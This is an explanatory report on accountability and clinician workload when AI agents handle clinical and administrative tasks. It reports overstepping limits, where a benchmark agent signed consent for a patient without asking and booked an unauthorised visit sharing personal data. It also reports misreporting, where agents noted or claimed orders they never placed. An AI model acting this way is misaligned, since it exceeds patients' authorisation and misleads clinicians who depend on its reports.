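# Clinical accountability and clinician workload when AI agents carry out clinical tasks

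## What clinical agents do and what accountability means

A clinical AI agent is software that carries out part of a patient's care over several steps. It looks things up in the medical record, chooses what to do next, and uses other programs to do it. Hospitals and clinics have begun to use agents to answer patients' calls, take medical histories and prepare paperwork, and one US state is trying them on prescription renewals. The doctor, nurse or pharmacist who used to do the task usually keeps the authority to decide and is still accountable for the result. How a hospital divides the work strongly affects whether this is fair and whether supervising an agent is less demanding than doing the task.

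### One prescription, three arrangements

Suppose a patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for four years and has a week of tablets left. Renewing the prescription is routine, but someone first has to confirm that the patient's blood pressure is under control, that a recent blood test shows healthy kidneys and a normal potassium level (the drug can disturb both), that no new medicine interacts with it, and that the patient is not pregnant. Then the prescription goes to the pharmacy and the patient gets a message. These steps form a small clinical workflow, the sequence of tasks, decisions and handovers through which a patient receives care.

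Software can do more or less of this work. In a drafting arrangement, the software fills in the renewal form and shows the latest blood results beside it; the doctor reads both, decides, and sends the prescription. In an approval arrangement, the software does the checks and recommends renewal, and once the doctor clicks to approve, it sends the prescription, messages the patient, and books the next blood test. When software acts alone, it does all of this before any doctor has looked at the case. A doctor may review a batch of renewals later, or see only the cases that the software passes on because of a rule or an uncertainty signal, which is known as escalation.

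### What makes software an agent

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026), a narrative review, defines an agent by its action loop, in which the system pursues a goal by observing information, choosing actions, using tools, receiving feedback and updating its next steps. In the renewal, the software might find a potassium result from 14 months ago, which is too old under the clinic's rules. It would then search a nearby hospital's records, find a test from March, read the value and move on to drug interactions. If that search found nothing, it would ask the patient to book a blood test and hold back the renewal.

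Other medical software leaves people to act on its output. A risk score uses the patient's age, blood pressure and test results to estimate, for example, the chance of a stroke in the next ten years. A chatbot can tell the patient what to do about a missed tablet, then does nothing until the next question. An ambient scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. The note may contain the line "continue lisinopril", but the doctor still has to send the prescription.

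An agent's work is much harder to supervise than a chatbot's answer. Kantor (2026) points out in *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* that a chatbot's answer comes from a single run of the model, whereas an agent's output may rest on dozens or even thousands of runs that the user never sees. If the software matched the March blood test to the wrong patient, every later step would build on that error, and the recommendation would still look sound. A doctor who read only the recommendation would have little chance of catching the error. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that the thing to evaluate may now be "an orchestrated sequence of models, data sources, tools, and human interventions".

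Product labels are a poor guide to what clinical agents do. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, include Sunoh.ai, an ambient scribe, in their table of clinical agents, though a scribe that only drafts notes has no action loop. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, has a scribe that also queues up orders based on the conversation, according to its *Real results right now* (2026). A better guide is what a product may do before a person steps in. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, call the distinction between recommending and executing critical, and call for explicit clinician approval for high-impact actions.

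The hospital largely decides where in the workflow that approval happens. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use, not as a capability of the agent. If the clinic changed its permissions, the same renewal agent that had waited for approval could act alone.

### Who answers for the renewal

People often use terms such as responsibility and accountability loosely, so this section defines them. Responsibility is the duty to make sure a particular task is done properly. Decision authority is the recognised power to make or approve a decision about a patient's care. Oversight means watching the work of another person or a program, with the power to step in. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision or result and to face the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the narrower, legal obligation to compensate for harm. It often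 depends on the standard of care, which is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the circumstances.

Suppose a renewal goes wrong under the approval arrangement. An outside laboratory faxes a dangerously high potassium result, but the fax sits in a folder, and the agent recommends renewal based on an older test. The doctor approves it along with forty others, and the patient ends up in hospital with a disturbed heart rhythm.

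The clinic's records team was responsible for getting outside results into the chart. The doctor had decision authority and used it, so she is accountable. The patient, her employer and perhaps the licensing board can ask her why she approved the renewal. If her click also counted as an attestation, a signed statement that she had reviewed the record, she may have to defend that too. The medical director had oversight of the programme and may have to explain why a doctor was approving forty renewals in one sitting. Depending on the law, the doctor, the clinic, the developer or some combination of them could be liable. The agent did most of the work but has none of these duties, because it has no licence or money to lose.

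Accountability is less clear when an agent acts without a doctor's approval. The closest thing to a human decision about the patient is then the clinic's earlier decision to use the agent for similar patients. A doctor who never saw the case can hardly explain a prescription issued in their name.

One way to avoid that gap is to keep a clinician in the loop, which means that a clinician must review an AI output before it affects care. Google researchers did this with g-AMIE, an experimental agent that interviews patients and drafts an assessment without giving them individual medical advice. A primary care physician then edits the draft, authorises the advice and "retains accountability" for the decision (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The paper compares this to settings where physicians co-sign prescriptions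 that nurse practitioners or junior doctors propose. The comparison fits the physician's role, but a nurse practitioner has a licence and professional duties of her own, and software has neither, so a physician who co-signs for an agent takes on the share of accountability that the nurse would have carried.

Oversight and decision authority can also belong to different people. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes that advanced practice nurses review AI output first in primary care, and that an authorised clinician review anything involving a diagnosis, a medication change or an executable order.

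### The American Medical Association's classes

Medical billing has the most developed official vocabulary for describing how much of the work software does. US physicians report their services with Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes, which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. *CPT Appendix S* classifies AI software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels. The table follows the appendix's definitions, as revised in May 2026. The blood pressure examples are illustrations, not AMA rulings.

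| Class | What the software produces | What the clinician does | Blood pressure example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score and no conclusion | Interprets the data and reports on it | A clear display of a month of home readings |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or category, with no independent conclusion | Uses it as one input to a decision | A stroke risk score |
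| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or treatment | Accepts or rejects it | "Renew lisinopril", pending the doctor's answer |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it | The renewal goes out at 5 p.m. unless the doctor cancels |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that the software starts by itself | Reviews performance, typically over many actions, and can intervene | The renewal goes out at once; the doctor reviews results monthly |

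"Autonomous" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. At Level I the software only recommends, so the approval arrangement belongs there. The three arrangements above leave out Level II, where the doctor's silence counts as consent, so the renewal goes out even if she is off sick. Even Level III requires physician oversight. Richard Frank, a physician who co-chaired the working group behind the taxonomy, told the AMA that autonomous devices would still be "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

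The classes also do not separate agents from other software, because they depend on the output and its role in care, not on how many steps the software took to produce it. AAPC, a US association for medical coders, gives automated retinal imaging as an example of autonomous AI. The system analyses pictures of the eye and reports the result, which does not require an agent. An agent that books appointments probably has no class, because the output must be useful in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

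AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports that the CPT code set had one AI-classified code in 2021 and has since accepted 43. According to the announcement, the taxonomy's terms help physicians judge how much oversight an algorithm needs. The terms do not settle who is liable when a renewal harms someone.

### Measuring the clinician's work

An agent can greatly change a clinician's work without changing their formal duties. Instead of looking up a potassium result, the doctor reads, checks and sometimes corrects what the software found. Whether this verification work is easier depends on its cognitive load, the mental effort it demands.

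The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed it felt), performance, effort and frustration. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), from the HRI Scale Database, quotes the scale's developers, who relate the three demand scales to the task itself and the other three to the person's interaction with it. In *NASA TLX Questionnaire*, the performance scale runs from "perfect" to "failure", so a high number is bad on every scale.

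NASA computes the overall score as a weighted average. In the standard procedure, the person goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times the person picked it, and with ratings *r* the score is

(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

A doctor who has just approved forty renewals might rate the session out of 100 as follows: mental demand 70 (weight 5), temporal demand 80 (4), frustration 60 (3), effort 50 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 5 (0). Her weighted score would be 980/15, or about 65. The plain average would be 49, because it includes the low rating for physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk. Some researchers use the plain average, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

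NASA-TLX relies on people's own impressions and usually covers one task rather than a working day. A bigger problem for studying agents is that doctors may well report a low workload when they are showing automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output when other available information shows it is wrong. A low score is therefore good news only if there is also evidence that the doctor still catches errors.

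Time logs do not rely on impressions. Electronic record systems store a timestamp when a clinician opens a chart or signs an order, and researchers use these to calculate minutes per patient or minutes worked in the evening. The logs miss phone calls, corridor conversations and thinking away from the screen, and they do not measure how demanding the work was. If an agent cuts a prescription renewal from two minutes of familiar clicking to thirty seconds of close checking, the log shows a 75% time saving, but the doctor may be more tired at the end of the hour, especially if the clinic fills the time saved with more renewals.

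Developers' figures are mostly of this kind. Ochsner Health, a US hospital system, reported that Epic's patient assistant saved call center staff more than 1,000 hours over 10 months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). That is about 23 hours a week, or just over half a full-time job. The figure does not measure clinicians' effort.

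Burnout questionnaires cover a longer period. The best known, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, measures emotional exhaustion, detachment from patients and the sense of accomplishment at work. Burnout matters more to most clinicians than the difficulty of a single task, but it also depends on staffing, pay and management, so if it changes after a hospital installs an agent, it is hard to tell whether the agent was the cause. The questionnaires also miss clinicians who burned out and quit.

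### Agents in use in late 2026

Agents were very rare in hospitals a year ago. In December 2025, HIT Consultant (2025) reported that 17 of more than 3,000 respondents interviewed by the research firm KLAS had mentioned agentic AI, and that one organization was using it. Microsoft's *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, published soon after, found that 43% of surveyed US health executives were piloting or testing agents and 3% had them in live workflows.

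Simpler tools are far more common than agents. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals that use Epic had adopted ambient scribes. Epic says more than 85% of its customers use its AI, but that figure covers every kind of feature, not just agents. In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 300 health systems were using Epic's record summaries. Its platform for building agents, Agent Factory, was still limited to early adopters, and wide release was planned for 2027. One early adopter, ECU Health, had built an agent to summarize requests to its transfer center.

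Developers are now giving AI tools the ability to act. Since October, Epic's agents have been able to perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). The scribe company Heidi launched a version of its product that executes tasks as well as writing notes, according to Pennic's *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (2026). MUSC Health in South Carolina extended its voice agent, "Emily", to its retail and specialty pharmacies (Pennic, 2026, *MUSC Health Expands Epic-Integrated AI Agent “Emily” to Retail and Specialty Pharmacy*). When Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the first phase of Doctronic's Utah renewal pilot, doctors were still reviewing the agent's work. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has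 only just begun a programme on how to bring agents safely into hospital workflows, according to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026).

Most early deployments are administrative, and there is little evidence behind them. Of the 29 systems that Xu and colleagues graded, 20 had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had reached only the tier for early observation, simulation or bench testing, and none had a prospective study of its effect on patient care.

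## Which tasks and decisions are handed to agents

Handing a task to an agent involves several decisions besides the choice of task. The clinic has to settle which records the agent may read, which programs it may use, what it may do with them, who can stop it and who makes the final decision. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, recommend that researchers write all this down before a study begins, in a "task-and-authority map". For the lisinopril renewal agent, in the arrangement where a doctor approves each renewal, the map might look like this:

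| Part of the handover | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Renew lisinopril for patients who are stable on it |
| Data it may read | Medication list, blood pressure readings, kidney and potassium results |
| Tools it may use | Record search, drug interaction checker, patient messaging |
| Actions it may take | Recommend a renewal, ask the patient to book a blood test; never change the dose |
| What stops it | A high potassium result, a pregnancy or a missing test; the nurse in charge can also switch it off |
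| Who decides | The patient's doctor |

El Arab and colleagues would also record the model, the prompts and the information the agent keeps between cases, since changing any of these can affect how the agent behaves.

A clinic can use its software to enforce much of this division of tasks. Record systems commonly exchange data through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), in which reading a record and creating a new entry are separate requests. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a copy of such a system, with one group of tools for reading test results, notes and medication orders, and another for creating prescriptions, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. An agent with only the reading tools might conclude that a patient needs a new drug, but it could not order one. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes an intermediate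 level of access, in which the agent can write a high-risk order but the order stays a draft until an authorised clinician signs it. In that design, an agent earns more autonomy for one type of task at a time, and an automatic cut-out can withdraw it.

Limits that exist only as instructions are much weaker. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. In one case, a patient who needed a mobility device allowed the agent to contact the primary care office and sign that office's consent form. The form had a box confirming that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it. In all 16 runs, the agent ticked the box without asking the patient. It also booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic that the patient had never authorised, and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and member ID. The agent could have avoided both errors by asking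 the patient two short questions.

The same agent can have different powers at different points in a workflow. Dinc and Ardic sketch one that follows patients on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests. It reads each result and sends alerts by itself, but a human has to consent before the dose changes. El Arab and colleagues call these modes informing, recommending and executing, and warn against treating the modes as a scale of risk. An agent that wrongly informs a patient that chest pain can wait could do far more harm than one that books an unnecessary appointment.

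### What the nursing studies tested

The map comes from a scoping review, which charts existing research without pooling the results. El Arab and colleagues published it in November 2026. It examined what AI systems do in nursing and related work, and who keeps the authority. They searched five databases, most recently on 10 September, and followed up citations, finding 847 records, or 640 without duplicates. They read 91 reports in full and kept 28, of which 23 dated from 2026. They left out preprints, so the review probably misses some of the newest systems.

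Many of the 28 reports used the word "agent", but the reviewers judged each system by its behaviour. They applied three tests:

- The system takes more than one action towards a goal.
- Something it learns along the way changes what it does next. A change in the wording of an answer does not count.
- Depending on what it finds, it uses an outside tool or information source, changes something in its environment, or hands the case to someone else. A lookup that happens in every case does not count.

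Two reviewers coded every report separately and settled their disagreements by discussion. They marked a feature as unclear if the report described it too vaguely, and recorded a failure only if there was evidence that the feature was missing. Thirteen reports met all three tests, four were unclear and 11 failed.

Of the 13 studies that qualified, four were about robots in simulations or laboratory demonstrations, with no nurses or patients. Three tested clinical systems offline, two were about education and two about information for patients. Only two studied nurses and an agent working together in live care. One of these agents handled outpatient reception, and the other phoned patients before procedures. Two more systems in the review worked with real patients, but both failed at least one test. One took histories from people with balance problems, and the other interviewed patients before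 they saw a specialist.

The exact counts call for some caution because they are counts of reports, several of which, including the four on robots, came from the same groups or described related systems. The reviewers also did not calculate how often they disagreed before discussion, and reclassifying one borderline robot study would reduce the count of 13 to 12. These problems do not affect the more important finding that live evidence is very scarce.

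Whether a system counts as an "agent" under this classification also has little to do with how much power a clinic has delegated to it. A chatbot for people with stomach cancer passed all three tests because it checked each question and looked up documents only when it needed them, but it could only answer questions. A delirium prediction system made up of several AI agents failed because it looked up evidence in every case. The pre-procedure caller passed, although its designers barred it from giving medication advice and a nurse had to sign off every call. A simple script that renewed every lisinopril prescription on the first of the month would fail because it adapts to nothing, but it would have more power over patients' treatment than any of these systems.

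### How much hospitals delegate in practice

In all four of the review's patient-facing workflows, a nurse or doctor kept authority over clinical decisions. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from US interviews, held between August and December 2025, with 20 people who develop, install or use AI in health care. Nearly all of them said that humans still oversee the work, especially in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one researcher called current systems "0% autonomous". The interviewees disagreed, though, about what an agent is. Developers tended to mean software that plans, divides up a problem and uses tools, while people closer to the clinic often meant an automated workflow with fixed steps.

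They gave several reasons. One was safety. A professor of medicine had asked a system which clinical trials a patient could join, and it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. Another was liability, because a surgeon who remains "on the hook" for the outcome has good reason to check the software's work. Regulation has also moved slowly. One interviewee knew of only one system based on a large language model that was approved as a medical device in the European Union, and it worked under direct clinician oversight.

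The last reason was that hospital systems do not connect well. To order a wheelchair, nurses, doctors and administrators have to pass forms to one another, and an agent that only fills in the forms leaves much of the work undone. An executive said that suppliers' agents work best on the suppliers' own platforms, but a patient's care rarely stays on one platform. This obstacle is mostly technical, unlike the others, and may already be shrinking now that Epic's agents can act in other companies' applications.

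Twenty interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Most of the interviewees worked at academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and the sample included few frontline clinicians who had little exposure to AI. Patients, hospital administrators and regulators were also under-represented. The researchers relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not observe any system at work. Their conclusion that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care is too strong, because automated retinal imaging can already report a result by itself. Near-total oversight is believable as a description of agents in 2025, but it is a weaker guide to late 2026.

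### Is administrative work safe to delegate?

Many companies have started with prior authorisation, in which an insurer must agree to pay for a treatment or test before the patient gets it. A doctoral student in biomedical data science told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that start-ups choose prior authorisation and billing because these tasks "do not generally deal with patient safety". She did not think anyone would ever want an agent to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing medicine. The reasoning is that a wrong diagnosis or dose can injure someone directly, while staff can correct a wrong form.

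That holds only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose a patient has back pain and new weakness in one foot. Her doctor suspects that a disc is pressing on a nerve and orders an MRI. The insurer pays for back scans only after six weeks of physiotherapy, unless the patient has new weakness. The clinic's agent enters the right patient, the right scan and a correct code for back pain, but it does not attach the doctor's note, which is the only record of the weakness.

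The insurer refuses the scan on day 3. The agent files the refusal in a queue for the billing team, who open it on day 10, find the missing note and appeal. Approval arrives on day 20 and the scan takes place on day 27. By then the nerve has been under pressure for almost four more weeks, and the foot may never fully recover. The agent made no diagnosis and chose no treatment, but the patient waited as long as if a doctor had decided to delay the scan. The doctor could have fixed the request in a minute on day 3 if the agent had been set up to send her the refusal, but a clinic that thinks of the task as paperwork is unlikely to set it up that way.

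A scheduling agent can do similar damage by booking an urgent referral into the next routine slot. But some clinical tasks carry less risk than they seem to. One interviewee described software that helps program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five. The clinician reviews the settings before they take effect, and so has a chance to catch a bad suggestion.

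The most important factors are how long an error can stay hidden and whether anyone can still undo it. By that standard, the student's claim is roughly right for billing, where a wrong code mainly costs money, but wrong for prior authorisation and doubtful for clinical notes. In the same study, the head of a health AI start-up warned that if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without human oversight, some mistakes would eventually severely affect people's lives.

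### Tests inside record systems and insurers' websites

Agents can leave out attachments when they handle administrative tasks. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 135 tasks in prior authorisation, appeals against refused claims, and equipment orders, using replicas of a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. When they read through Claude Opus 4.6's failures, they found that the agent often avoided downloading and uploading files, although it had the tools to do so. It also lost details it had read earlier and rarely went back for them.

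A task counted as complete only if every step was right, because a small omission can invalidate a real submission. GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the steps right but completed only 26.7% of the tasks. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, told Stanford Medicine (2026) that the size of the gap surprised him, but a large gap is expected when tasks have this many steps. The average task had between 12 and 13, and if each step succeeded independently 82.8% of the time, the agent would complete only about 9% of tasks. The real figure was higher, probably because the errors clustered in the harder tasks.

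*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested longer administrative workflows, including the insurer's side of prior authorisation and phone outreach to patients. Agents could not edit a step after submitting it, as in much real work. Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues concentrated on doctors' work and adapted their tasks from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, but it also covers research and medical images, so only part of it tests work in patient records.

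| Test and date | Tasks | Best model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthAdminBench, April 2026 | 135 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.3% | Not reported |
| χ-Bench, May 2026 | 75 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% |
| PhysicianBench, May 2026 | 100 | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| HealthAgentBench, October 2026 | 75 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.3% | Not tested |

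About half of the failed checks in PhysicianBench involved clinical reasoning. In the two models that the researchers examined closely, the agent had usually left out a detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, and outright wrong conclusions were rare. The benchmark's overall results therefore do not mean that agents would harm half of all patients. Nearly a fifth of the failed checks involved actions, and the most common error was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. This error is more worrying because a doctor who read only the note would believe, for example, that an urgent referral had been sent.

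Scores also depend heavily on the setup. According to Steel's *HealthAdminBench* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6's score in the standard setup rose from 14.8% to 51.9% when it received the structure of each web page as text instead of a screenshot, and detailed instructions for each task took some agents above 90%. A hospital that writes out the procedure for one narrow task can expect much better results than the averages above. Anthropic reported 51.9% for both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in June 2026, but it used its own version of the test, with extra guidance for each website, so those scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

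Agents do much better on short tasks. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 completed 91% of the tasks in MedAgentBench, an earlier test made up mostly of single steps such as ordering one blood test, and 98% once it had a memory. However, *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that MedAgentBench never places the orders. It checks that a request has a readable format and returns a success message. Some of the requests in the paper's own runs would have failed in a working record system.

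Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran each of 50 tasks five times with identical inputs. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a fairly high randomness setting, the agent placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 28 tasks it recorded a different value, dose or test, and in 26 it placed an order in some runs but not in others. The researchers chose small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, so these rates do not apply to the leading models. But the benchmark failed all five runs in 22 of the 43 tasks, so its scores did not show that the agent's orders for the same patient differed.

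*PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, found that some claimed to have taken clinical actions when they had not used any tool to do so. The best agents passed the safety checks in 97–99% of conversations, and the weakest accounted for most of the failures. A hospital can catch these false claims by comparing the agent's messages with the orders in the record, but a patient at home has no such check and may wait for an appointment that nobody has booked.

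## Clinician approval before an agent's work takes effect

Clinics usually guard against such errors by requiring a clinician to approve an agent's work before it takes effect. How well this protects patients depends on how often the agent is wrong and how many of its errors the clinician notices. Most research on how well doctors notice errors has studied simpler tools, which draft notes and messages or suggest diagnoses. An agent's longer chain of steps probably makes its errors harder to spot.

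### What the doctor sees and signs

The approval screen for a lisinopril renewal might show the patient's name, the dose, the latest blood pressure and potassium results, and the words "meets criteria for renewal", above buttons to approve, edit or reject. The doctor can read all this in a few seconds, but checking it takes much longer. She would have to open the laboratory report to confirm that the potassium result is recent and belongs to this patient. A drug prescribed by another clinic may appear only in a letter, and possibly no one has asked whether the patient is pregnant.

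Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agents to Governance*, expect clinicians to do most of this checking. They want clinicians to compare each output with the health record and clinical evidence, and to look for omissions as well as false statements. When clinicians use an agent, they also want them to confirm that it is working on the right patient and to monitor its actions with the help of tool-use logs. A doctor who did all of this would repeat much of the task.

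Improving AI drafts does not by itself remove the need to check them. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and changed only about 8% of the content. They still had to verify everything, which the paper calls an "accountability paradox", because they did not know in advance which parts would need changing.

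Editing an agent's work is also more complicated than editing a text. If a doctor changes "20 mg" to "10 mg" in the agent's summary, the software also has to change the pending prescription and the message telling the patient what to take. The PhysicianBench tests showed that an agent's notes and orders do not always match, so a doctor who sees only the summary could correct it and still send the wrong dose. An approval screen should therefore show the order and the message themselves.

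If the doctor rejects the renewal because the potassium test is too old, the patient still needs a new test and enough tablets to last until the result arrives. The doctor has to arrange both unless the clinic has assigned this work to someone else. A busy doctor therefore has a reason to approve a doubtful case, since rejecting it may take ten minutes and approving it takes one click.

The doctor's signature certifies that she reviewed the renewal and authorised it. It does not show which results she opened, and it applies equally to those she skipped. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, one cardiology clinic's account of using Epic's scribe, states the usual rule that the clinician "remains fully responsible for what is signed". This kind of review protects patients only if the reviewer is good at it and actually does it, as Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring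 to editing*, but a signature is not evidence of either.

### How many errors get through

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past the reviewer:

errors reaching patients = number of outputs × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose a clinic replaces an older drafting tool with a more accurate one. The doctor becomes less vigilant, and the share of errors she catches falls from 60% to 20%. The table shows the result for these invented numbers and for two variations.

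| Arrangement | Drafts | Error rate | Share caught | Errors caught | Errors reaching patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older tool | 1,000 | 4% | 60% | 24 | 16 |
| Better tool | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| Better tool, no review | 1,000 | 1% | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| Better tool, twice the drafts | 2,000 | 1% | 20% | 4 | 16 |

Patients are safer with the better tool, even though the doctor catches a much smaller share of its errors. They would be safer even if nobody reviewed its drafts. With the older tool, 1.6 errors per 100 drafts remain after review, and the better tool makes fewer than that before review. A hospital that judged the change only by the doctor's catch rate would wrongly conclude that care had become more dangerous.

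The review now achieves very little, though. With the better tool, the doctor finds one error in every 500 drafts, compared with about one in every 42 with the older tool. If the clinic also uses the time saved to double the number of drafts, as many errors reach patients as before, although each patient's risk is still half what it was.

The formula leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. The better tool produces 990 correct drafts, and if the doctor wrongly changed 0.5% of them, she would add about five errors while removing two. The formula also counts a misspelled street name and a tenfold overdose as one error each, so a clinic should apply it separately to errors that could seriously harm someone. It doesn't include the number of errors doctors make when they write everything themselves, which a clinic needs to know before it can decide whether eight errors is a good result.

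In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at UC Davis Health rated an ambient scribe's draft notes from their own visits. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. Real error rates are hard to measure, and these figures are probably too low because the ratings would not include errors the physicians overlooked.

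Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, avoided this problem by comparing notes with transcripts. They ran 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, then used two AI models from different families to try to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Some of the errors were invented names or dates that a link to the patient's record might have prevented, and excluding those reduced the share of notes with errors to 24.8%. But when the researchers varied the standard for what counts as an error, the share of faulty notes in their samples ranged from 28% to 97%. A supplier's error rate therefore means little without its definition of an error, and a clinic that uses the formula has to apply the same definition to the share of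 errors caught.

### How often doctors notice

Biro and colleagues ran a widely cited test of how well doctors review drafted messages. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

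The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 80% said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload.

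The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it cannot show that the drafts caused the misses. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft. Doctors in practice may also be more selective about which drafts they use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. However, four of the study's 18 drafts were faulty, a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept, and doctors may pay less attention when errors are rarer.

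There is much less evidence on notes. Raka and colleagues found no study that measured the accuracy of the notes trainee doctors sign. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of the drafts unedited. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated, so leaving some unedited doesn't show carelessness. Still, if 5.3% of the pilot's 7,545 notes contained a potentially serious error and the physicians caught a third of these, about 270 notes would have gone into patients' records uncorrected. The true number may be much lower, since a physician who has just talked to the patient has a good chance of noticing a false statement.

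Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group given error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. About 70% of participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

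Half of the recommendations in the first group were sound, so the faulty ones probably did more damage than these averages suggest. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect doctors missing the help of good advice rather than errors that bad advice caused. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below that baseline.

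Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a fictitious AI product that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. These figures are probably worse than a hospital would see in practice, because a real tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would soon lose its users' trust.

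Doctors may defer to any confident advice, whether or not it comes from a computer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made the participants less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaced AI drafts with a junior doctor's would not necessarily get more careful reviews.

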